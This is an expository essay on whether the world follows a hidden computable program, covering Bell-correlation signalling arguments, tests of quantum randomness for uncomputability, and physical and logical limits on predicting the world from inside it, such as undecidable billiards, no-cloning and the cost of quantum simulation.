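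Small irregularities in radioactive decay data do not support the idea of a hidden deterministic rule. Wolfram's *Quantum randomness* notes that the most accurate measurements show 1/f noise (fluctuations that are stronger at lower frequencies), but attributes it to the detectors and perhaps to electromagnetic fields from the decay products.

### A computable mechanism would allow signals

Bell's theorem provides a stronger argument against a hidden program. In any deterministic model that gives S above 2 and respects measurement independence, one experimenter's setting must influence the other's results. This influence can stay hidden, as it does in Bohmian mechanics, but Bendersky, Senno and colleagues proved in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (2016) that it cannot stay hidden if a program computes the results.

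In round n, Alice chooses a setting x and Bob chooses a setting y, each 0 or 1, and an unknown program computes their results. In infinitely many rounds, one person's result must depend on the other's setting. Otherwise all but finitely many rounds would be local, and S could not stay above 2. If Bob's result, B(x, y, n), depends on Alice's setting, then B(0, y, n) and B(1, y, n) differ for some y. If Bob knew the program, he could choose that y and work out Alice's setting from his own result.

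Bob can learn the program from examples. He and Alice agree beforehand on their settings for some rounds, which he uses for learning. He searches the programs that run within a chosen time limit and adopts the first one that reproduces all his results so far. When a program fails, he moves on to the next that fits. Since the true program is on the list, he makes only finitely many mistakes.

In the other rounds, Alice uses the bits of her message as settings. Bob uses his current program to find a setting that would reveal her bit. From some round onwards his program is right, but he never knows for sure that he has reached that round.

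If the learning rounds were all the odd ones, Bob might settle on a program that was right in odd rounds and wrong in even ones. He and Alice therefore mix the learning rounds with the others in an order that no program within the time limit can predict, although a slower program can generate it. If Bob needs M rounds of length T, a message from more than cMT away, where c is the speed of light, reaches him before light could. A deterministic model of Bell correlations that forbids such signals must therefore be uncomputable.

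### What a defender of the short program can deny

The proof assumes that Bob knows some upper limit on the program's running time. Bendersky and colleagues justify this with a physical bound, which allows a system of mass m at most 2mc²/(πħ) steps per second, or about 5 × 10⁵⁰ for a kilogram. A defender of a hidden deterministic rule can reply that the bound applies to computers inside the universe and not to whatever program runs it. The proof also assumes that each result depends only on the round number and the two current settings. In a universe run by one program, a result might also depend on many other things that Bob cannot know.

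A defender could also accept that signalling is possible in principle. Bob needs a finite number of rounds, but no one can bound that number in advance. If the program contained a secret 256-bit seed, he might have to work through about 10⁷⁷ programs. Experiments have not tested signals that would take that long to set up, so the hidden influence could be as hard to uncover in practice as a good cipher is to break.

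The most natural reply is that Alice's settings are not free. If one program runs the whole universe, it also produces her choices. In a round where it makes her choose 0, the value of B(1, y, n) describes something that could never have happened. The mechanism could then be local, as in 't Hooft's theory, but this is superdeterminism and faces the same objections.

Bohmian mechanics avoids the conclusion in another way. Its results depend on random starting positions, so no program can compute them from the settings and the round number alone.

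*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) gives a related argument. It begins with the imaginary device of Popescu and Rohrlich, in which Alice's and Bob's results differ exactly when both settings are 1. Suppose that Alice's settings are an incompressible sequence but a program can compute her results. Bob could then run the program and, whenever his own setting was 1, learn her setting by comparing her computed result with his. That would be a signal, so if signals are impossible, her results must be uncomputable.

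The argument also works for quantum correlations that laboratories can produce, when the measurements use a chain of many angles. It does not rule out that everything in the universe is computable, including Alice's settings, as a believer in the short program would say.

### Proofs that quantum bits are uncomputable

An endless series of fair coin tosses is uncomputable with probability 1, because all possible programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the tosses have zero probability of matching the output of any given one. The computer scientist Cristian Calude, the physicist Karl Svozil and colleagues wanted to show something stronger, that certain quantum measurements always give an uncomputable series.

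Their proof uses the version of the Kochen–Specker theorem that identifies a measurement with no prior value. Suppose someone repeats such a measurement forever, preparing the system afresh each time, and a program correctly computes infinitely many of the results in advance. The proof assumes that any result computable in advance already has a definite value. The predicted results would then have prior values, which contradicts the theorem, so no program can correctly compute more than finitely many of them. Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018) call this property bi-immunity in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*.

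Bi-immunity is stronger than uncomputability. Inserting a 0 after every digit of a Martin-Löf random sequence gives a sequence that is still uncomputable, but a program can predict every second digit, so it is not bi-immune. A sequence can also be bi-immune without being Martin-Löf random. Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, note that nobody knows whether any quantum device is certain to produce Martin-Löf random sequences.

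The proof also assumes noncontextuality, which Bohmians reject and a defender of a hidden program can reject too. It makes no prediction that a laboratory could check directly, because some program can print any given finite record, and only an infinite record can be uncomputable.

### Looking for uncomputability in data

Calude, Abbott and others nevertheless looked for indirect signs in finite records. Their most interesting tests use random bits to check whether a number n is prime. The Solovay–Strassen method picks a number a between 1 and n − 1, raises it to the power (n − 1)/2, divides the result by n and compares the remainder with a quantity called the Jacobi symbol. The two always agree if n is prime, but they disagree for at least half the possible values of a if n is an odd composite number.

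For n = 9, choosing a = 2 gives 2⁴ = 16, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 9. The Jacobi symbol is 1, and the two values would match if 9 were prime, so 9 is not prime. Choosing 4, 5 or 7 also shows this, but choosing 1, 3, 6 or 8 does not. If a source supplied only 1s and 8s, 9 would look prime.

Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved in 1978 that a randomized primality test never gives a wrong answer if its choices come from a long enough incompressible string. Strings that give a wrong answer are so rare that a program can specify one by its position in a list of them, using far fewer digits than the string contains, so they are compressible. If bits from a quantum source are closer to incompressible than software output is, they might perform better in these tests.

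Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, compared ten strings of 2³² bits (about 4.3 billion) from each of five sources. Two were quantum devices, one commercial and one from a laboratory in Vienna. The others were the digits of pi, a Mersenne Twister, and Mathematica's generator, a cellular automaton. The researchers ran a primality test on Carmichael numbers, which are composite but easy to mistake for primes, and found no significant difference between the sources.

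Other tests did separate the quantum devices from the software. One measured how unevenly short blocks of digits appeared. The average score was between 40,000 and 61,000 for pi and the two programs, 207,200 for the commercial device and 337,100 for the Vienna device. When a fair coin is tossed 4.3 billion times, the totals of heads and tails typically differ by about 50,000, so the software was closer to an ideal coin than the quantum devices were. The differences are evidence of small flaws in the hardware, and they give no reason to think that its output is uncomputable.

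Abbott and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, using 80 strings of 2²⁶ (about 67 million) bits from each of six sources. The quantum bits came from a three-level superconducting circuit, to which the Kochen–Specker theorem applies. The team ran four versions of the primality test, three of which used all 246,683 Carmichael numbers with at most 16 digits.

In two versions of the test, the researchers found no significant difference. In another, the quantum strings needed fewer bits than most of the other sources to show that all the Carmichael numbers were composite. The researchers then swapped every 0 and 1. This cannot change whether a string is computable, but the quantum strings now did worse by about the same amount, so their original advantage came from a slight bias in the device.

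The remaining version used only the ten odd composite numbers below 50 and counted how often every choice of *a* failed to show that one of them was composite. The quantum strings differed from three of the software generators before the swap and from none after it. Abbott and colleagues call this result ambiguous and report no conclusive evidence of uncomputability.

Kavulich and colleagues designed a much larger search, with 100 strings of about 1.68 billion bits from each source and all 8,220,777 Carmichael numbers up to 10²⁰. One of their quantum sources measures vacuum fluctuations at the Australian National University. The other, in their own laboratory, had produced only 6.4 million bits, so they cut these into 100 pieces and repeated each more than 26,000 times. The repetition made the strings highly compressible, which let the researchers check whether their tests could detect an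 obvious pattern. These strings failed all but one of the randomness tests in the standard Dieharder suite.

A larger search of this kind is still unlikely to reveal uncomputability. Two of the four software generators in the comparison, AES and Threefish, are cryptographic. The primality test is a fast program, so by Yao's theorem a secure generator must produce practically the same test results as true coin tosses. A clear difference between quantum bits and AES output would therefore be a sign of bias in the quantum device or a weakness in AES, and would not show that the quantum bits were uncomputable.

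Agüero Trejo and colleagues suggest testing the quantum generator itself by sending photons through its circuit and then through a second circuit that reverses each step. If the photons return to their original state, the generator is probably performing the measurement that the theorem requires. Concluding that its output is uncomputable still depends on the theorem's assumptions.

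## Could a computer inside the world simulate the world's own future?

Even if the world were deterministic and people knew all its laws, a computer inside it could not predict everything. Data about distant events arrive too late, a forecast can change the thing it forecasts, some questions can't be solved by any general method, and nobody can read or copy an unknown quantum state. Each of these obstacles still allows plenty of ordinary prediction, and several depend on conditions that no real machine meets.

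### Data that arrive too late

An event here a day from now can depend on anything currently within one light-day, and a signal from that distance takes a day to arrive. A predictor here therefore has complete data only when the event happens, which is too late to predict it.

Older data can't fill the gap, because by noon a predictor can have seen only events whose light has had time to arrive. A fast particle an hour's travel away may have given no visible sign of itself yet, so the predictor can't tell from what it has seen whether the particle exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a description of the world must include the claim that nothing else exists, which no list of observations contains.

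A radio signal travels only slightly faster than a high-energy cosmic ray, so it can give little warning of one. A proton with an energy of 10 billion electronvolts travels at about 99.6 per cent of the speed of light. If a space station one light-day away, nearly six times as far as Neptune, detected the proton and immediately radioed a warning, the message would reach the Earth about six minutes before the particle. For a proton with a hundred times as much energy, the lead would be 0.04 seconds. A day's notice of the slower proton would require stations about 0.6 light-years away in every direction.

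This limit matters only for fast influences. An asteroid approaching at 20 kilometres per second from one light-day away takes about 41 years to arrive, so astronomers could have decades of warning. The limit also would not stop anyone from predicting when a nucleus in a shielded box will decay, if something inside the nucleus fixed its decay time and an instrument could read it.

### A lamp that does the opposite

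In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described an agent who learns of any prediction about their behaviour and then does the opposite. A simple circuit can do the same. Suppose a computer has to display, one minute before noon, whether a lamp will be on or off at noon. The circuit has a light sensor facing the screen. It switches the lamp off if the screen shows "on" and on if the screen shows "off", so whatever the computer displays is wrong.

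Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that such a device is physically possible and asks what would happen if Laplace's intelligence had to reveal its predictions to one. The device is consistent with determinism. The laws fix what the screen will show and what the lamp will then do, and an external observer could predict both. But in every history the laws allow, the computer shows the wrong answer or no answer, or the circuit fails.

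If a lamp is wired to do the opposite of what a computer's screen predicts, the prediction on the screen will always be wrong. The computer can still work out what the lamp will do, and it could print the correct answer inside a sealed box while the screen shows the wrong one. Wiring the lamp to the printer as well would prevent this, but a second computer with no connection to the lamp could still get the answer right. The paradox therefore limits what a particular computer can announce, without making the lamp unpredictable for everyone.

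A forecast can influence an event and still be correct. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed this in 1954 for public forecasts such as election predictions. Suppose a radio station announces that x per cent of drivers will take a certain bridge, and the announcement puts some of them off, so that only 80 − x/2 per cent take it. A forecast of 53.3 per cent comes true. If the response changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one correct forecast always exists. The lamp can have no correct forecast because it jumps between two states.

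### A question for every device

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turned the paradox into a theorem that does not involve a lamp. The theorem covers all the histories that the laws of nature allow. A device is part of the world, so each history u determines its setup X(u), such as the program and data loaded into it, and its conclusion Y(u), which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can reliably answer a yes-or-no question if it has a setup such that Y(u) is the true answer in every history with that setup.

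No device can reliably answer the question of whether its own conclusion will be "no", because the correct answer is always −Y(u), the opposite of the device's answer, Y(u).

Wolpert also turned this into a question about the rest of the world. Suppose a computer shows "yes" or "no" at noon, in a classical world whose laws fix both the future and the past. Let G be the set of all states of the world at noon in which the screen shows "yes", and let H be the set of states that G turns into by midnight. The computer is asked whether the world will be outside H at midnight. If it shows "yes", the world is in G at noon and will be in H at midnight, so the answer is wrong. If it shows "no", the world will be outside H at midnight, because only states in G lead to H, so the answer is wrong again.

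Extra time, more computing power and loading the correct answer into the program do not get around the theorem. It doesn't rely on chaos, the speed of light or quantum theory, and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) notes that results of this kind hold even in a finite classical universe. They also apply to instruments and records, so no measuring device or memory is infallible about everything.

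Two devices also can't always predict each other. If one person sets device A to give the same answer as device B, and another sets B to give the opposite answer to A, the devices can't both succeed. Wolpert proves the related result that a universe can contain at most one device of the strongest kind, the theory's equivalent of a universal computer.

The question about H is very artificial, because it asks whether the world at midnight still contains traces of a particular display at noon. Wolpert also proves that for any given question, some device, in this abstract sense, can answer it. The theorem rules out a machine that is right about everything, but it doesn't prevent forecasts of eclipses, rain or the decay of a nucleus.

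### Popper and the description that contains itself

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine cannot predict all of its own future states, even under classical physics. It would need a complete description of its present state, but storing that description changes the state, so the machine would need a new description, and so on without end. Popper concluded that classical physics is not deterministic.

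That conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine's inability to predict itself is compatible with laws that fix everything it will do. The regress is also avoidable. Consider this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that any program can be rewritten to work with a complete description of itself.

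*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe can contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, itself included. The proof assumes that a program can calculate how the universe changes and that the universe contains a universal computer with unlimited memory. For any period, such as an hour, there is then a program that takes the present state of everything outside the computer and calculates the state of the whole universe at the end of that period.

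The program finishes after the hour it simulates is over. If the computer held the result, written out in full, at the moment the result describes, the result would have to contain a complete copy of itself as well as a description of everything else.

The delay also resolves the objection that a computer simulating itself has to simulate a computer simulating a computer, and so on without end. Suppose the simulation runs ten times slower than the world. After 1,000 seconds, it has covered the first 100 seconds. The simulated computer has covered the first 10, and the computer inside that one has covered the first second. Each layer covers a tenth as much time as the one above it, so the total work is finite.

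A simulation like this reproduces the past, so it can't be used for forecasting. It also needs the complete state of the outside world as input, and no one could collect that in time because information can't travel faster than light. Wolpert proves what is mathematically possible but doesn't settle whether our universe allows it.

### Motion with no general method of prediction

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing used the same trick as the lamp to find a limit on calculation. His idealised computer, now known as a Turing machine, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Suppose a program could test whether any given program, run on any given input, will ever stop. Another program could then apply this test to itself, run for ever if the result is that it will stop, and stop if the result is that it won't. The test would be wrong about that program,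 so no such test exists. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no program can answer it in every case.

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, found the same limit in the motion of a single particle. The binary digits of the particle's position represent the tape of a Turing machine. The doubling map, which doubles a number and drops any whole part, only shifts the digits. Moore's rule also changes a few digits next to the binary point, then shifts the rest left or right depending on what those digits were, as a Turing machine does. A particle bouncing among a finite set of mirrors can carry out this rule, because curved mirrors can spread or squeeze a bundle of possible paths. Determining whether the particle will ever enter a certain region is then the same problem as determining whether a program will ever stop.

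Someone who knows the exact starting number of the doubling map can find the millionth result by looking up the millionth digit. For Moore's particle, knowing the exact start isn't enough to tell whether it will ever enter the region. An observer can follow the particle step by step, but if it hasn't entered after a million steps, it may still do so later.

Moore's systems needed three dimensions, and he called them "somewhat contrived". *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) shows that one ball on a flat table with fixed walls can run any computer program. If the program stops, the ball hits a wall head-on and retraces its path for ever; otherwise, it never repeats its path. No general method can decide whether a program will stop, so none can decide whether a given path is periodic. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*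 (2025) reports similar behaviour in steady flows of a viscous fluid.

The table would be impossible to build because its walls have infinitely many facets, which become smaller and smaller. The ball hits smaller ones as the program moves along the tape. By the tenth cell, the facets are 3⁻³² times as wide as the strip that represents the tape. If the strip were a metre wide, they would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres wide, less than 1/100,000 the width of an atom.

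Wolpert told Quanta Magazine (2025) that undecidability puts "inviolable" limits on human knowledge. But undecidability concerns questions with no time limit. A computer can always determine whether the ball will enter the region within the next thousand bounces by calculating each one. A device with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so it either stops within 2ⁿ steps or repeats itself forever. Wolpert also notes that experiments cannot measure the undecidable properties of physical systems.

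### Processes without shortcuts

A forecast is useful only if the calculation finishes before the event. This is easier when a shortcut lets the calculation skip the intermediate steps. For example, some linear congruential generators multiply their state by a constant a at each step and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. The state after a million steps is the remainder of a¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the seed, and repeated squaring finds that power in about 25 multiplications.

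Wolfram argues that many processes, in nature as well as in cellular automata, are computationally irreducible. A cellular automaton is irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to carry out all n steps, as *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explains. Wolfram's Rule 30, whose middle column is disorderly, is a natural candidate.

This definition is hard to make precise. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) says that it still had no robust formal version and cites work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how someone represents the problem.

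Irreducibility doesn't rule out prediction either, because a faster machine can carry out the same steps sooner. If a mechanical model of Rule 30 took a second per step, a laptop could compute tomorrow's pattern in moments. Irreducibility is more of an obstacle for a computer inside the world that has to simulate all of it. It would have to carry out every step of everything, including its own steps, so it couldn't get ahead of the world.

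A further criticism is that people rarely need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped neighbouring cells of an automaton into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and sampled the result only at intervals. They chose the blocks so that the simplified pattern followed a rule of its own. One of the automata they simplified is known to be irreducible and able to run any program. According to *Prediction* (2010), this was Rule 110, which became relatively simple and predictable when treated this way.

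In physics, aggregate quantities are often predictable even when the details are not. *Prediction* gives the example of an office with about 10²⁵ air molecules. Their individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, but the share in the left half of the room stays close to one half, typically deviating by about three parts in ten trillion.

Simplifying doesn't always work. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* notes that Rule 30 seems to resist simplification. Simplifying also fails where one small event has large effects, as when someone chooses a road based on the next click of a Geiger counter.

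### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

Even if the quantum state always follows the Schrödinger equation, a predictor still needs to know the initial state. In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, proved that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

The proof uses the linearity of the Schrödinger equation. Suppose a machine copies an electron's spin onto a second electron, so that both are "up" if the first was "up" and both are "down" if it was "down". Now give the machine an electron whose amplitudes for "up" and "down" are both 1/√2. By linearity, the result is the same combination of the two earlier results, so the pair has amplitude 1/√2 for "up, up" and 1/√2 for "down, down". But two separate copies of the original electron would have amplitude 1/2 for each of the four joint results, including "up, down" and "down, up". These states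 are different, so the machine has failed to copy the spin.

The no-cloning theorem does not rule out copying known states. A physicist who knows how an electron was prepared can prepare a million more in the same way. The theorem also allows imperfect copies of unknown states. The best possible copying machine turns one unknown spin into two copies, each of which has a five-in-six chance of passing a test for the original state.

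Because of the no-cloning theorem, a simulator can't make an exact copy of the world's state and run it forward. A quantum computer could take in the actual state of some atoms, but doing so would remove that state from the atoms, so their future would no longer be the one the computer was meant to predict.

### The cost of a quantum simulation

A known quantum state can still be too large to store. A qubit has two amplitudes, and n qubits together have 2ⁿ, one for each possible string of n measurement results. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits need about 17 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory. Fifty qubits need about 18 petabytes, roughly a million times as much. Three hundred qubits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

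In a 1981 lecture published as *Simulating Physics with Computers* (Feynman, 1982), the American physicist Richard Feynman asked for an exact simulation in which the size of the computer grows only in proportion to the region of space and time it simulates. Storing the probability of every arrangement of particles breaks this rule, even without quantum theory. Ten distinguishable particles that can each be at any of 100 points have 100¹⁰ possible arrangements, and each extra particle multiplies that number by 100.

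A computer can avoid calculating all the probabilities by making random choices so that each result occurs as often as it does in nature. For an ordinary random process this takes few computing resources, because each simulated particle moves at random and the computer stores only one arrangement at a time.

Feynman showed that this method fails for quantum theory if each part of the computer is classical and responds only to its neighbours. In his example, two entangled photons always give the same result when they meet polarisers at the same angle. In a computer of this kind, each photon must therefore carry a list of answers, one for each angle. A photon that passes at 0 degrees is blocked at 90 degrees, so its answer must change in at least one of the three 30-degree steps between them. If the experimenters set the polarisers to randomly chosen angles 30 degrees apart, the photons can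 therefore give the same result at most two-thirds of the time. Quantum theory predicts cos² 30°, or three-quarters, and experiments agree with it.

This is a version of Bell's theorem. It shows that the world is not a network of local classical processors, unless the experimenters' choices are correlated with the photons, a possibility that Feynman mentions. An ordinary computer can still simulate the experiment, because one processor can calculate both results in the same place, however far apart the simulated photons are.

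Simulating a quantum system also does not always take exponential resources. A computer can store fewer numbers and recalculate them as needed, which takes more time. The full state of 56 qubits, the number used in the first experiment that certified random bits from a distant quantum computer, would fill about 1.2 exabytes. No supercomputer has that much memory, but supercomputers could still check the quantum computer's answers. Weakly entangled systems often take much less computation to simulate. No fast classical method is known for strongly entangled systems in general, but nobody has proved that none exists.

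Feynman suggested building the simulator from quantum parts. Fifty qubits can hold a 50-qubit state without storing a list of its amplitudes. But measuring the simulator gives one of the possible results at random, which may differ from the result in the real system.

### Reproducing the statistics or the history

A simulation can aim to reproduce the statistics of a process or the actual events, past or future. Feynman was content with the first. He argued that if nature is unpredictable, a good simulation gives each result with the same probability as nature does, without matching nature case by case.

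The statistics of a physical process are often easy to reproduce. A program with a 256-bit seed can imitate a Geiger counter that averages 30 clicks a minute. No feasible test would distinguish a good imitation from a real record, but the simulated clicks come at different times from the real ones.

To reproduce the real clicks, the computer needs a record of them. At that rate, a day contains about 43,200 clicks. Storing each gap between clicks to the nearest millisecond takes at least about 12.4 bits on average, so the whole day takes about 540,000 bits, or 67 kilobytes. If the decays happen by chance, no method can reliably do better, and nobody can write tomorrow's record in advance.

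*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) applies a similar distinction to the whole universe. It finds several obstacles to simulating our universe exactly, including the regress of computers that simulate computers. It finds no such obstacle to an outside simulation of a universe that behaves like ours but isn't identical to it.

A computer inside the world would also need energy to simulate it. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* describes a 2025 paper in which the astrophysicist Franco Vazza uses limits on energy and information to argue that a universe like ours cannot simulate a similar one. Simulism objects that this does not address the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that we may be living in a simulation, but the objection does not matter here because a computer inside our world has to obey our physics.

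### A short description of everything

Tegmark (1996) argues in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* that a complete description of the world could be short even though a description of what we see is long. He assumes that the Schrödinger equation always holds, as in the many-worlds account.

Suppose a physicist measures the spins of 1,000 electrons, each equally likely to be up or down. The final quantum state contains a branch for every possible record, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in all. A short program can describe that state, because it only has to specify how the electrons started and what the physicist did. But the record in a typical branch takes about 1,000 bits to describe. In the same way, a few words describe the set of all numbers between 0 and 1, while almost every number in it has endless digits with no pattern.

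Tegmark applies this to the whole universe. If its early state was simple, that state and the laws together are a short description of everything that follows. Gravity amplified tiny quantum differences that were present from the start, so the Earth forms a metre further north in one branch than in another. All the branches together remain as simple to describe as the early state, and the positions of the stars in our sky are complicated because we see only one branch.

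The argument assumes that the early state was simple, but nobody knows whether it was. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* raises other objections, including that black holes may destroy information when they evaporate, in which case the Schrödinger equation does not always hold. Tegmark accepts that the argument fails if collapse is real, because each random result then adds information to the state, one bit for every measurement with two equally likely outcomes.

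With a short description of the world, a computer could calculate everything from the beginning instead of waiting for distant data. But the calculation might take far longer than the age of the universe, because a short program can be very slow. Even when it finished, the output would cover every branch, and the computer would need an address to find ours. The address takes about one bit for each even-odds quantum event in our past. People can collect some of those bits by observing the world, but on the many-worlds account there is no single right address for tomorrow. In Bohmian mechanics, the particles' starting positions determine one right address, but quantum equilibrium prevents anyone inside the world from reading it.
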